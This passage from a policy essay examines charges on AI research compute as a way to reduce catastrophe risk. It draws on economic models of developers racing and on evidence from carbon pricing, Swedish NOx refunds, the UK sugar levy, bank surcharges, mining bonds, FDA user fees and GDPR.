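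| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% | About 8% |
| Shared danger only | 0.33% | 12% | About 10% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Removing the contest closes more of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done before developers are made to bear the full harm they add. The order matters because the contest and the ignored harm multiply each other's effects. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm will take three times as much risk for the same chance at the prize. In the 75% case, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap if done first and 39% if done second. In the 25% case, it closes 69% if done first and 20% if done second. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case.

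If a charge made each developer pay for the danger it imposed on the other two, only the contest between them would still push them to take risks. The charge would cut the chance of catastrophe from 25% to about 8% if AI is moderately dangerous, which is most of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if AI is as dangerous as the scenario assumes, the charge would still leave a 33% chance of catastrophe, down from 75%.

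A corrective charge should also cover losses outside the industry, which Gan leaves out. Suppose outsiders would lose ten times as much as the three developers combined. A developer charged for all of that harm would count 11 times as much harm as one charged only for the industry's losses. It would stop speeding up when a month saved did 0.25% of harm to the industry, the same point as under the common rule. A large enough charge could therefore offset the contest's pressure to speed up, but officials would have to estimate the outside harm.

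A government could also tax the prize for winning the race. In Gan's model, if the prize were two-thirds smaller, racing developers would use 8.4% of their compute for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%. A tax on unusually high profits could therefore slow developers in a race, because those profits are a large part of their reason to hurry, even though the same tax would not make an ordinary firm produce less.

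Gan finds that both forces would disappear, without a tax or a limit, if every developer published its capability research immediately. No developer could then get ahead, and each would bear all of the danger its own research added. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### Requiring more safety work

Governments could instead require developers to do more safety research. Gan finds that racing developers would partly cancel the benefit by speeding up. If all three had to devote 25% of their compute to safety, they would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving none to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would then be 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if they also followed a common rule on capability research.

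Something similar happens if safety research becomes more productive. A 25% improvement would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept the same pace, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. A charge that paid for better safety research could lose some of its benefit this way. The model probably overstates this speed-up, because its developers lose no revenue when they take compute away from customers.

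Gan finds that the same response limits what the White House accord's audits could achieve. Turning the accord's controls into law would make them binding but would still not limit the pace.

A pledge by one company to slow down would not do much better. If one of the three companies cut its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two would slow from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what binding all three to the rule would achieve.

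Extra safety work looks better for a single regulated developer with no rivals to respond to. In his companion paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early in the takeoff period, could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability.

### Developers who think the danger is small

In Gan's model, developers know how dangerous their work is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society and whose beliefs the regulator cannot observe.

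Suppose releasing a model would earn the developer $100 million. Society expects the release to do $200 million of harm, but the developer expects $20 million. If the developer must pay for the harm after it happens, it expects to pay $20 million and releases the model. If it must pay society's estimate of $200 million in advance, it withholds the model.

An advance charge can therefore lead a developer to make the right decision about release, but Guerreiro and colleagues show that it works less well for decisions about testing. The developer can test a model by first releasing it to a limited number of people, which may reveal how harmful it is but also exposes those people to the harm. An optimistic developer expects good results and profitable sales afterwards, so it wants to test on too many people. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers,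 a developer that sees twice as much benefit relative to cost will test on four times as many people.

The regulator could correct this with a tax that depended on each developer's beliefs, but developers would then pretend to be more worried than they were to pay less. A single tax rate can only suit the average developer. Guerreiro and colleagues get the best result by limiting the size of the test, then approving or withdrawing the model based on what the test reveals. They note that a tax could do the same if it confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from the right choice, but such a tax would effectively be a limit.

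Their result does not depend entirely on disagreement. Even when everyone has the same beliefs, making developers pay afterwards fails, as lawsuits do, if the harm exceeds what they can pay. But Guerreiro and colleagues report that in a 2025 model without hidden beliefs, Joshua Gans found that advance taxes could achieve the best outcome. They think making developers pay for harm afterwards works well when developers know much more than regulators, mostly agree with them and can pay.

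A charge on research compute avoids part of this problem, since the developer pays for each chip-hour whatever it believes. The safety bond described earlier is more vulnerable, because a careless developer that believed it was careful would post any bond that a careful developer would.

### Why faster progress can justify waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In their model, each sector can keep its old methods or switch to the new technology, which improves faster. If the danger proves real, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The longer nothing goes wrong, the less likely the danger seems, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where the technology would do the least damage and add others gradually.

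Suppose AI would raise a sector's output from $100 billion to $120 billion a year, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden danger. If it does, the danger has a 10% chance of striking each year. AI would then do $180 billion of damage a year, and there is a 50% chance that the sector would be unable to stop using it. If the old methods improve by 1% a year and AI by 2%, and people discount the future at 5%, being unable to stop would cost $4.5 trillion. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 1% chance of this each year, so the expected cost is $45 billion a year. That exceeds the $20 billion gain, so the sector should wait.

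If years without bad news lowered the 20% to 5%, the expected cost would be about $11 billion and the sector should switch. But if AI improved by 4% a year instead of 2%, the damage would also grow faster. Being stuck would cost $8.5 trillion, the expected cost would be about $21 billion, and the sector should keep waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore find that a faster-improving technology can call for slower adoption when the possible damage is large.

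They find that taxes could produce the right pace if each sector had its own rate, but that a rule treating all sectors alike generally cannot. A flat charge on compute is such a rule. They also find that a government could still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk was low enough.

The argument for waiting assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use AI. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, Gans showed in 2024 that faster adoption may be better if people learn by using AI and can reverse its adoption. Gans's assumptions fit everyday harms, which people can notice and stop, better than a loss of control over AI, which might be irreversible.

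### When developers slow down on their own

Developers may also hold back without any charge, since a disaster would hurt them too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change how fast their capability advances at any moment, choosing a speed between 0 and 1. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate a as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate b as its rival's capability rises.

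In the simplest version, the disaster rate is the same no matter how far capability is ahead of safety. If the rate is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms cannot sustain a pace that keeps capability level with safety, because either would do better by racing. If the rate is above (1 − g)a, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race regardless, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival never did. Between those values, the firms might do either. They would both prefer to hold back together, but one firm cannot bring that about alone.

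With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If faster safety research raised g to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the firms would be willing to hold back at much lower levels of danger. Fudenberg and Koh also find that patient firms are more willing to hold back.

The model includes no charge, but it can be used to work out what kind might help. A tax that took the same percentage of profits at every level of capability would reduce the profits from racing and restraint by the same proportion, so neither cutoff would change. A charge that took a larger share of profits as capability rose would reduce *a*. If *a* fell from 2 to 1.5, the cutoffs would be 0.25 and 0.75. Firms facing a disaster rate of 0.4 could then sustain restraint, which they could not do before. They might still race, though, unless each expected the other to hold back.

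That expectation depends on what firms can see of each other's progress. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, restraint lasts only if the delay before the rival responds is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten that delay. In their other 2026 paper, *Racing to Ruin*, firms facing a high enough risk would stop if and only if their rivals did. When firms cannot observe one another well, each may keep going in the hope that the other will stop first.

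### Changing the assumptions

Gan's main comparison is fairly robust. When he varied the takeoff period from 9 to 36 months and held the strength of the contest fixed, the chance of catastrophe ranged from 66% to 79% under racing and from about 4% to 10% under the common rule. Removing the contest first closed at least 91% of that gap each time. The importance of the contest is less certain, because it falls as AI becomes less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, developers would put more than half of their compute into capability research even with no prize for speed.

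The case for slowing down depends much more on whether safety knowledge keeps growing. In Gan's model, if it stopped growing, a slower developer would spend longer exposed to the same danger, and neither racing developers nor whoever set a common rule for them would choose to slow down. A charge that paused capability research but left safety research short of resources could have nearly the same effect.

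In Gan's model, safety knowledge depends on the share of compute that developers give to safety, not the amount, so a charge on all compute would slow capability without slowing safety learning. In Jensen and colleagues' model the amount matters, so the same charge can slow safety research too, and it backfires when θ is below α/β. A charge on capability research alone can lower the risk under either assumption. It does so in Jensen and colleagues' model if θ is positive, and in Gan's if safety research is productive enough for the extra time to outweigh the longer exposure.

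## What fees and taxes did in other industries

No government has yet charged AI developers for research compute, so evidence on how they would respond has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have measured how charges affected power stations, drink makers, banks, mines and parents.

### Carbon prices

A carbon price makes emitters pay for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through either a tax or tradable permits. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations* (Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues, 2024) combined 80 studies of 21 schemes. Most of the studies estimated what emissions would have been without the price, often using similar firms or regions that did not face one. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4%, or by 6.8% after a correction for journals' preference for statistically significant results.

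Price levels did not explain why some schemes cut emissions more than others. China's eight pilot markets charged less than $8 a tonne on average and cut emissions by 13.1%, while the European Union's market charged about $20 and cut them by 7.3%. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues think the main reasons are that emissions were cheaper to cut in China and that fewer other policies were already cutting them there. They also think a government can show emitters that it is serious even with a low price, and cite evidence of this from Guangdong province.

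Within a single scheme, a higher price seems to cut emissions more. *Dual CO2 mitigations with diminishing margins*, a study of Chinese power stations from 2021 to 2024, found that generating units short of permits cut their emissions by about 3.5%. The effect was small while permits were cheap and plentiful, and grew after 2023 as the rules tightened and prices rose.

Piseddu, Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Carbon Pricing*, dispute how much the 2024 review proves. Nearly half of the studies it covered had a medium or high risk of bias, and only about 30% of the estimates came from tests sensitive enough to detect the expected effect reliably. The review handled these problems separately in its main results. When Piseddu and colleagues excluded estimates with either problem and let the expected effect differ between schemes, the number of schemes with a proven effect fell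 from 17 to nine. Eight of these are the Chinese pilots, which share one pooled estimate. The ninth covers power stations in the northeastern United States, where the carbon price averaged only $3 and a boom in cheap natural gas began at about the same time as the scheme. Piseddu and colleagues stress that the data are also too noisy to show that carbon pricing fails.

A modest compute charge would be even harder to evaluate. At the lower of the two elasticities tried earlier, a 10% charge would cut a developer's compute by 2%, which nobody could detect in a company whose compute quadruples every year. Fuel offers a rough guide to the elasticity. In reviews cited by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, a 1% rise in price reduces fuel use by 0.31% to 0.85% in the long run, a range that lies between those two elasticities. In some studies, people also respond more to a carbon tax than to an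 equal rise in the market price. If the same is true of chips, the response to past swings in rental prices would understate the effect of a tax.

The response to a tax also takes time. *Effects of Carbon Pricing and Other Climate Policies on CO2 Emissions* (Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats, 2025) finds, using data from 121 countries, that a carbon tax $10 a tonne higher reduces emissions per person by 1.3% in the short run and 4.6% in the long run. If emissions close the same share of the remaining gap to their long-run level each year, half of the long-run reduction takes about two years. A compute charge that worked at that speed would have to begin well before an 18-month takeoff.

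### A charge that firms get back

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for emitting nitrogen oxides, which damage lungs and acidify lakes. The charge was 40 kronor per kilogram until 2008, when the government raised it to 50. Almost all the money goes back to the same plants, in proportion to the energy they produce, so cleaner plants gain at the expense of dirtier ones.

The table applies the 2024 rates to three imaginary plants that each produce 100,000 megawatt-hours. The rates come from *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), a report by Naturvårdsverket, Sweden's environmental protection agency.

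| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Charge | Refund | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 500,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor | Gains 361,000 kronor |
| 0.176 kg (average) | 880,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor | Pays 19,000 kronor |
| 0.3 kg | 1,500,000 kronor | 861,000 kronor | Pays 639,000 kronor |

*Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* (Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner, 2009) reports that emissions per unit of energy fell by 40% in the first three years of the charge. By 2024 they had fallen by about 57%. These figures only compare emissions before and after the charge, and Sweden had also been setting emission limits for individual plants since 1988, so the charge may not account for the whole fall. But emissions from industrial processes, which the charge doesn't cover, have fallen by only about 18% since 1990, while those from industrial combustion have halved. *Refunded emission payments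 and diffusion of NOx abatement technologies in Sweden* (Bonilla Londoño, Coria and colleagues, 2015) also found that the charge had a significant effect on whether plants installed equipment to clean their exhaust gases.

Some of the improvement came from measurement. The law made plants monitor their emissions continuously, and a survey of 114 plants found that about a third of the early reductions cost little or nothing, because operators only adjusted how the fuel burned. The rules also penalise plants with inadequate monitoring by making them report a calculated figure that is higher than their measurements. If AI developers could not account for some of their compute, a tax authority could likewise count it as research.

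The refund would transfer less well. A plant that cuts its emissions also shrinks the pool of money that it and the others share. If t is the charge per kilogram and a firm produces a share m of the group's energy, cutting a kilogram saves it

t × (1 − m)

As of the 2009 paper, the largest share any Swedish owner had held was 12%, which left that owner with 88% of the full incentive. An AI developer with half of the industry's output would keep 50%. The government would also have to choose what to base the refund on. Basing it on tokens sold to customers would give developers a reason to move compute out of research, but it would also subsidise wider use of AI.

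Progress in Sweden has stalled since the 2010s. In *Förslag till förändrad NOx-avgift*, Naturvårdsverket proposed refunding only 60% of the revenue from the NOx charge and ending an exemption for certain boilers in the pulp industry. It argued that the full refund weakens the incentive to cut emissions, and noted that the charge covered less than 30% of emissions from industry, power and heating. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner think the refund barely affects a small plant's incentive to cut emissions per unit of energy, but they agree that it rewards plants for burning more fuel, which a plain tax would not do.

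### Taxing chemicals by the damage they do

In 1990, the United States began taxing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *Issues in the Design of Environmental Excise Taxes* (Barthold, 1994) describes how Congress set a base rate per pound and multiplied it by each chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The base rate started at $1.37 and reached $4.35 in 1994. That year, the tax on a pound of CFC-11, a common chemical in foam and refrigeration, was the base rate. The tax on a pound of halon-1301, which is used in fire extinguishers and is ten times as destructive, was $43.50.

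American use of these chemicals fell quickly, and at first it fell by more than the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, required. That suggests the treaty's limits were not the only cause. But manufacturers knew that a ban was coming and were already developing substitutes, and there was no comparable market without the tax, so nobody can say how much of the fall the tax caused.

A tax rate based on harm instead of volume is attractive for AI. Chemists could estimate how much ozone a pound of each chemical would destroy. A comparable compute tax might charge ten times as much for an hour of frontier research as for an hour of customer service, but officials would have no such estimate to help them choose that multiple.

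### Two years' notice for soft drinks

On 16 March 2016, the British government announced a levy on sugary soft drinks, starting on 6 April 2018. Manufacturers and importers would pay 18p a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, 24p on those with more than 8 grams, and nothing on the rest. In *Impact of the announcement and implementation of the UK Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, Scarborough, Adhikari and colleagues (2020) tracked the drinks on supermarket websites and compared the share above the 5-gram threshold with the trend before the announcement.

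| Date | Timing | Change in share above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May 2016 | 50 days after the announcement | −0.1 percentage points |
| 15 February 2018 | 50 days before the start | −19.5 points |
| 26 May 2018 | 50 days after the start | −30.7 points |
| 17 February 2019 | End of the data | −33.8 points |

About 58% of the final fall had therefore happened at least 50 days before anyone paid the levy. Fruit juices and milk drinks, which are exempt, also became somewhat less sugary. After subtracting their change from both figures, 53% of the fall still came before that date. Manufacturers changed little in the first weeks and made most of their changes as the deadline approached. This timing is consistent with a response to the coming levy, though publicity about sugar may also have changed what customers wanted. By February 2019, only 15% of the drinks that the levy could cover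 were above the threshold.

People may not consume less sugar just because the drinks on sale contain less. According to a University of Oxford commentary on a study of household purchases, the amount of sugar people bought in soft drinks rose slightly between the announcement of the UK's soft drinks levy and its start. Results from after the start are better but still disputed. *Correction to SDIL analysis in BMJ by Pell et al (2021)*, from the British food campaign group Sustain, reports that the researchers behind a prominent study had to correct it but still think the levy may have reduced the sugar that households bought. Official figures quoted there show that total sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 34.3% between 2015 and 2020, though they do not show how much of the fall was due to the levy.

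An announced compute charge could also work before it took effect if developers had a cheap way to avoid it, such as passing a safety audit that earned a discount. Without one, notice could backfire. A developer whose compute quadruples every year would use 20 times as much during two years' notice as it had in the year before the announcement, and it would have a reason to move later work into that period too. Any dangerous capability it discovered in that time would remain known after the charge began, whereas drink makers can still take sugar out of their next batch. Congress dealt with a milder version of this problem in the ozone tax by also taxing chemicals that dealers already held when the tax began. A government could similarly count research compute from the day it announced the charge.

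Drink makers also wanted to know that the rules would last. The levy's lower threshold will drop to 4.5 grams in January 2028, according to Sustain, and the research institute IFS expects the planned reforms to do little about obesity. In the UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy*, ministers promised no further changes during this Parliament so that companies could invest in new recipes. A similar promise to AI developers would be risky, because officials might need to raise the charge as soon as they learned that a capability was closer or more dangerous than they had thought.

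### Banks at the end of the year

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began requiring the banks whose failure would do the most damage to fund more of their business with shareholders' money, which usually costs them more than debt. Under international rules, this surcharge ranges from 1% to 3.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. Regulators set it by scoring each bank on size, complexity, links to other banks and similar features. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets that moved from the 2% tier to the 1.5% tier would need $5 billion less of shareholders' money.

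Violon, Durant and Toader (2020), in *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks on Their Business Model*, found that banks on the international list slowed the growth of their balance sheets compared with other large banks. The surcharge's effect is hard to isolate because the listed banks faced many other new rules at about the same time.

Some banks also found a cheaper way to lower their scores, because many parts of the score used figures from the last day of the year. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow, 2022) found that systemically important banks cut back several activities at year-end, and that those with the most to gain from a lower score cut back more. *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) found a similar pattern among American banks,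 especially in derivatives. These banks therefore looked safer at year-end than they were during the rest of the year. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, proposed using averages over the year instead.

AI developers could do the same if a charge depended on how many chips they used on a certain date. Suppose a developer uses 1 million chips for the first 50 weeks of the year and sublets 400,000 of them for the last two. On 31 December it is using 600,000 chips, but its average for the year is about 985,000. Calero's proposed tax on a full year's research compute would be harder to avoid this way, as long as officials could check the records.

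### Bonds that fell short

Mining companies in the United States generally have to post a bond or other security for the cost of restoring the land before they dig. *Hardrock Mining*, a 2005 report by the Government Accountability Office, examined 48 mines on federal land whose operators had stopped work without restoring it. At about half of the mines, the security did not cover the cost of restoration, and the total shortfall was more than $50 million. Some operators had never posted the required security, some cost estimates were too low, and some of the companies that had guaranteed the bonds had gone bankrupt.

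A mining company's clean-up deposit can fall far short of the actual cost. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado abandoned it in 1992, leaving water contaminated with cyanide and metals. The company had deposited less than $10 million, and the clean-up cost more than $150 million. An audit of abandoned mines is bound to find failures, though, because it leaves out the companies that restored their land to get their deposits back.

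Oil and gas wells in Texas offer better evidence on behaviour. In the early 2000s the state began requiring all producers to post bonds. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that about 6% of producers left the market straight away, mostly those with poor environmental records, and that environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, improved sharply. The bonds were modest, at $25,000 to $250,000 for a whole company, but they could still have an effect because the insurers that guaranteed them had to judge which producers were likely to leave environmental damage.

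A financial guarantee is also less reliable when it depends on the finances of the company that gives it. Some states let large coal companies guarantee their own clean-up costs on the strength of their finances. Three of the largest, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, then filed for bankruptcy in 2015 and 2016. An AI developer that pledged its own shares would create the same weakness, because a disaster serious enough to make it forfeit the shares would probably also make them worthless.

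Bornstein and Bedi suggest a deposit that an AI company would get back with interest if its model caused no safety issues within a set period. They point to bottle deposits in Michigan, where people returned 95% of bottles after one year of the scheme. A shop can see whether a customer has returned a bottle, but a year without incidents is weak evidence that a model has no rare dangers. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a developer that deposits $1 billion has an expected loss of only $100,000. For such risks, the refund would have to depend on audits, as in the safety bond described earlier.

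### When a fine became a price

In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than $3, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those six centres almost doubled over the next few weeks, while the four centres without a fine saw no such change. When the six centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, parents kept arriving late just as often.

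One explanation is that parents had felt bad about making a teacher wait, and the fine turned the wait into a service they could buy, and a cheap one, since the fine was the same however late they were. Or parents may have feared something worse, such as losing their child's place, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations. It also tested only one small fine at ten centres, and a fine of 200 shekels might well have brought parents in on time.

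A small compute charge could similarly weaken AI developers' restraint. Some of that restraint comes from employees' consciences and public criticism, and an executive who has paid a government fee may find both easier to dismiss. The effect could be weaker than in Haifa, since large companies already weigh most decisions in money. But if it occurred, repealing the charge might not restore the old restraint, so even a trial at a low rate could do lasting harm. A government could reduce this risk by charging for compute within legal limits and requiring developers who breach those limits to stop the work, with no option to pay and continue.

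### Fees that pay for drug reviews

In 1992, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies for reviewing their new drugs, and the agency agreed to meet deadlines in return. The agency used the money to hire about 600 more staff. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, as the General Accounting Office reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002).

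Drug approval times had begun to fall before the fees were introduced, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the fees' effect. Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, found that more reviewers sped up approvals, whether fees or taxes funded the reviewers. If AI oversight works similarly, developers' fees would help by paying for staff, and general taxes could do the same. Faivre and Cen note that governments often struggle to compete with companies for AI experts, so an AI regulator might need more money than the size of its staff suggests.

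Faster reviews may have made new drugs less safe. The GAO found that the share of new drugs withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees to about 3.5% in the eight years after. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. A larger 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

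Critics argue that the fees have made the FDA dependent on the companies it regulates. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with the industry. For the first ten years, the law also kept the FDA from spending the fees on monitoring drugs already on the market, so the money supported fast approvals over later safety checks. Defenders reply that a company owes the same fee whether the FDA approves its drug or rejects it. This protects individual decisions more than the agency's priorities, since a company whose drug is rejected can still lobby for tighter deadlines at the next renewal.

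An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to charge than the FDA does. If it collected a fixed fee from each of five frontier developers and ordered one to stop work, it might lose a fifth of its income. Under New York's RAISE Act, the other large developers would have to make up the difference, so the regulator's budget would stay the same. Legislators should also set the regulator's goals without negotiating them with the developers, and avoid deadlines that make a late decision a worse failure than a wrong one.

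### Harms too rare to count

Officials could tell whether most of these charges were working because the harm happened often or left a measurable trace. Swedish plants record their emissions all year, and the researchers in Haifa could count late parents every week. Economists still disagree about how many carbon prices have worked, despite years of emissions data.

If a compute charge halved the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of getting through a decade without one would rise from about 90% to 95%. Officials could therefore learn almost nothing from ten safe years about whether the charge had helped. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the yearly chance was below 1%, they would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay equally dangerous throughout.

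A comparison group would help show whether a charge works, but a study for the Nordic Council of Ministers reports that governments have been reluctant to introduce environmental charges in stages that would allow one. An AI regulator could hardly create one either, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they all watch one another. Bank regulation is the closest parallel to the AI problem because crises are rare and regulators have to rely on indirect measures. Banks learned to improve their scores on those measures for a single day. An AI regulator would likewise have to judge a charge by research compute, audit results and minor incidents, and a developer could improve all of these figures and still cause a catastrophe.

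## Whether such costs favour the richest developers

A charge that every developer pays can still benefit some of them, because a company's profits depend on its rivals' costs as well as its own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how a dominant firm can exploit this. When its rivals' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or take their customers. It profits at once, without having to sell at a loss, as in a price war, or drive its rivals out of business. Government regulation can raise rivals' costs, and so can an industry-wide wage agreement. In the economist Oliver Williamson's analysis of an American mining case, such an agreement raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machines, though all of them paid the same wage.

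### When a firm gains from a cost it also pays

Salop and Scheffman's model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Suppose a measure raises the rivals' cost of making one more unit by M and the dominant firm's average cost by A. The dominant firm gains if

A < k × M, where k = 1 / (1 + e / ((1 − m) × f))

Here m is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy e% less and the rivals offer f% more. If m is 60%, e is 1 and f is 2, then k is 0.44. A $1 rise in the rivals' costs lets the dominant firm charge 44 cents more for the same output, so it gains as long as its own costs rise by less than 44 cents.

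Since k cannot exceed 1, a charge that added the same amount to everyone's production costs would fail this test. A uniform charge per chip-hour could pass it if the rivals used chips less efficiently than the dominant firm. Suppose the dominant firm needs one chip-hour to produce a batch of tokens and its rivals need three. A charge of 20 cents per chip-hour adds 20 cents to the dominant firm's cost per batch and 60 cents to its rivals' cost. The price rises by 27 cents, so the dominant firm gains. A charge on research compute may have the opposite effect, since pioneers have to run experiments that imitators can skip.

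Fixed costs are more useful to a firm that wants fewer rivals. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can gain from a fixed cost even if it pays as much as its rivals, or more. Suppose that each developer earns $1.6 billion before fixed costs in a market of two, and $0.9 billion in a market of three. Fixed costs are $800 million, so three developers make $100 million each. A licence fee of $100 million wipes out that profit, and one developer leaves. The other two then make $700 million each after paying the fee, $600 million more than before.

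This works in most standard models of competition between a few firms, because losing a rival raises each survivor's profit more when there are few rivals. In Hviid and Olczak's model, the firm that brought about the fee stays, because its rivals reason that it would not have pushed for the fee if it planned to leave. Among AI developers, the one with the least money would be more likely to leave.

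### The same revenue from two developers

The table uses the same two imaginary developers as before, which use 100 million and 10 billion chip-hours a year at $2 per chip-hour. Each of the three charges raises a total of $2.02 billion from the pair.

| Annual charge | Small developer pays | Large developer pays | Average added cost per chip-hour, small | Average added cost per chip-hour, large |
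|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion | $1.01 billion | $10.10 | $0.10 |
| 20 cents per chip-hour | $20 million | $2 billion | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| 22.4 cents per chip-hour above 1 billion | Nothing | $2.02 billion | Nothing | $0.20 |

The flat fee is five times the small developer's compute bill, so the small developer would close. A large developer that cared only about its market position would therefore campaign for the flat fee and against the threshold. It would also prefer the flat fee because the fee would not slow it down.

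Real fees may be far too small to have this effect. No company near the frontier would shut down over the $4 million share in the earlier example of New York's law. Faivre and Cen also think taxes suit small companies better than other rules do. A tax on electricity use grows roughly in line with a company's size, and even a small firm already has someone who files its taxes, whereas new AI rules might require it to hire compliance staff.

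### Who can borrow the money

A proportional charge can still favour richer developers, because developers pay for research years before they earn anything from it. Suppose a model starts to earn back its costs after three years. For each 20-cent charge, a company that can raise money at 8% a year then needs to earn back 25 cents, while a start-up whose investors expect 30% a year needs to earn back 44 cents. The start-up already faces the same relative disadvantage on the $2 price of the chip-hour, so the charge widens the gap in dollars by 10% but leaves the ratio between the two companies' costs unchanged.

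The difference is greater if the start-up cannot raise more money at all. With a fixed budget of $200 million, it can buy 100 million chip-hours at $2 but only 91 million at $2.20, a cut of 9%. A company whose investors will cover the charge might cut back by only 2%, in line with the lower of the two elasticities tried earlier. If both started with the same number of chip-hours, the company would then have 8% more than the start-up, although both paid the same rate.

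A multinational may also find it easier to move its computing somewhere with lower taxes. If it already runs data centres in several countries, it can do that more cheaply than a company that rents a few thousand chips near its office.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and offers some of the best evidence on how regulation affects competition in technology. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of vendors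 owned by Google and Facebook.

By the end of 2018, both overall figures had returned to their earlier levels. Advertising, which regulators had watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery does not prove that the effect was temporary, because websites had been adding vendors for years and the study had no clean comparison group to show how many they would otherwise have added. Enforcement was also weak. European regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

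Fixed compliance costs are probably not the main reason for this concentration, because the immediate change was in what websites bought. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less of a legal risk. That risk included fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Concentration also rose whether or not a website asked visitors for consent, so visitors' choices do not explain it. Something similar could happen in AI without any fee. If a hospital or bank were responsible for the AI it used, it might choose a famous developer over a start-up that was just as careful.

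Fixed costs mattered more for mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store. About a third of existing apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by 47.2%. Legal work costs about as much for an app with a thousand users as for one with a million. If it costs €1,000, the owner of an app that will earn only another €300 has good reason to delete it.

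In a survey of 650 German app developers, 85% named administrative burdens as a challenge, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. New apps had more users on average after the law, and developers may have launched only those that could cover a higher fixed cost. But the law also reduced what some apps could earn, for example by restricting targeted advertising, and an app that earns less from each user needs more users too. This evidence cannot fully separate the two causes. There was no good comparison group here either, because the law applied to almost every app with European users.

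NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a cost that discouraged small experiments also prevented some large successes. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' benefit from apps would be 32% lower in the long run, not counting any value they place on privacy.

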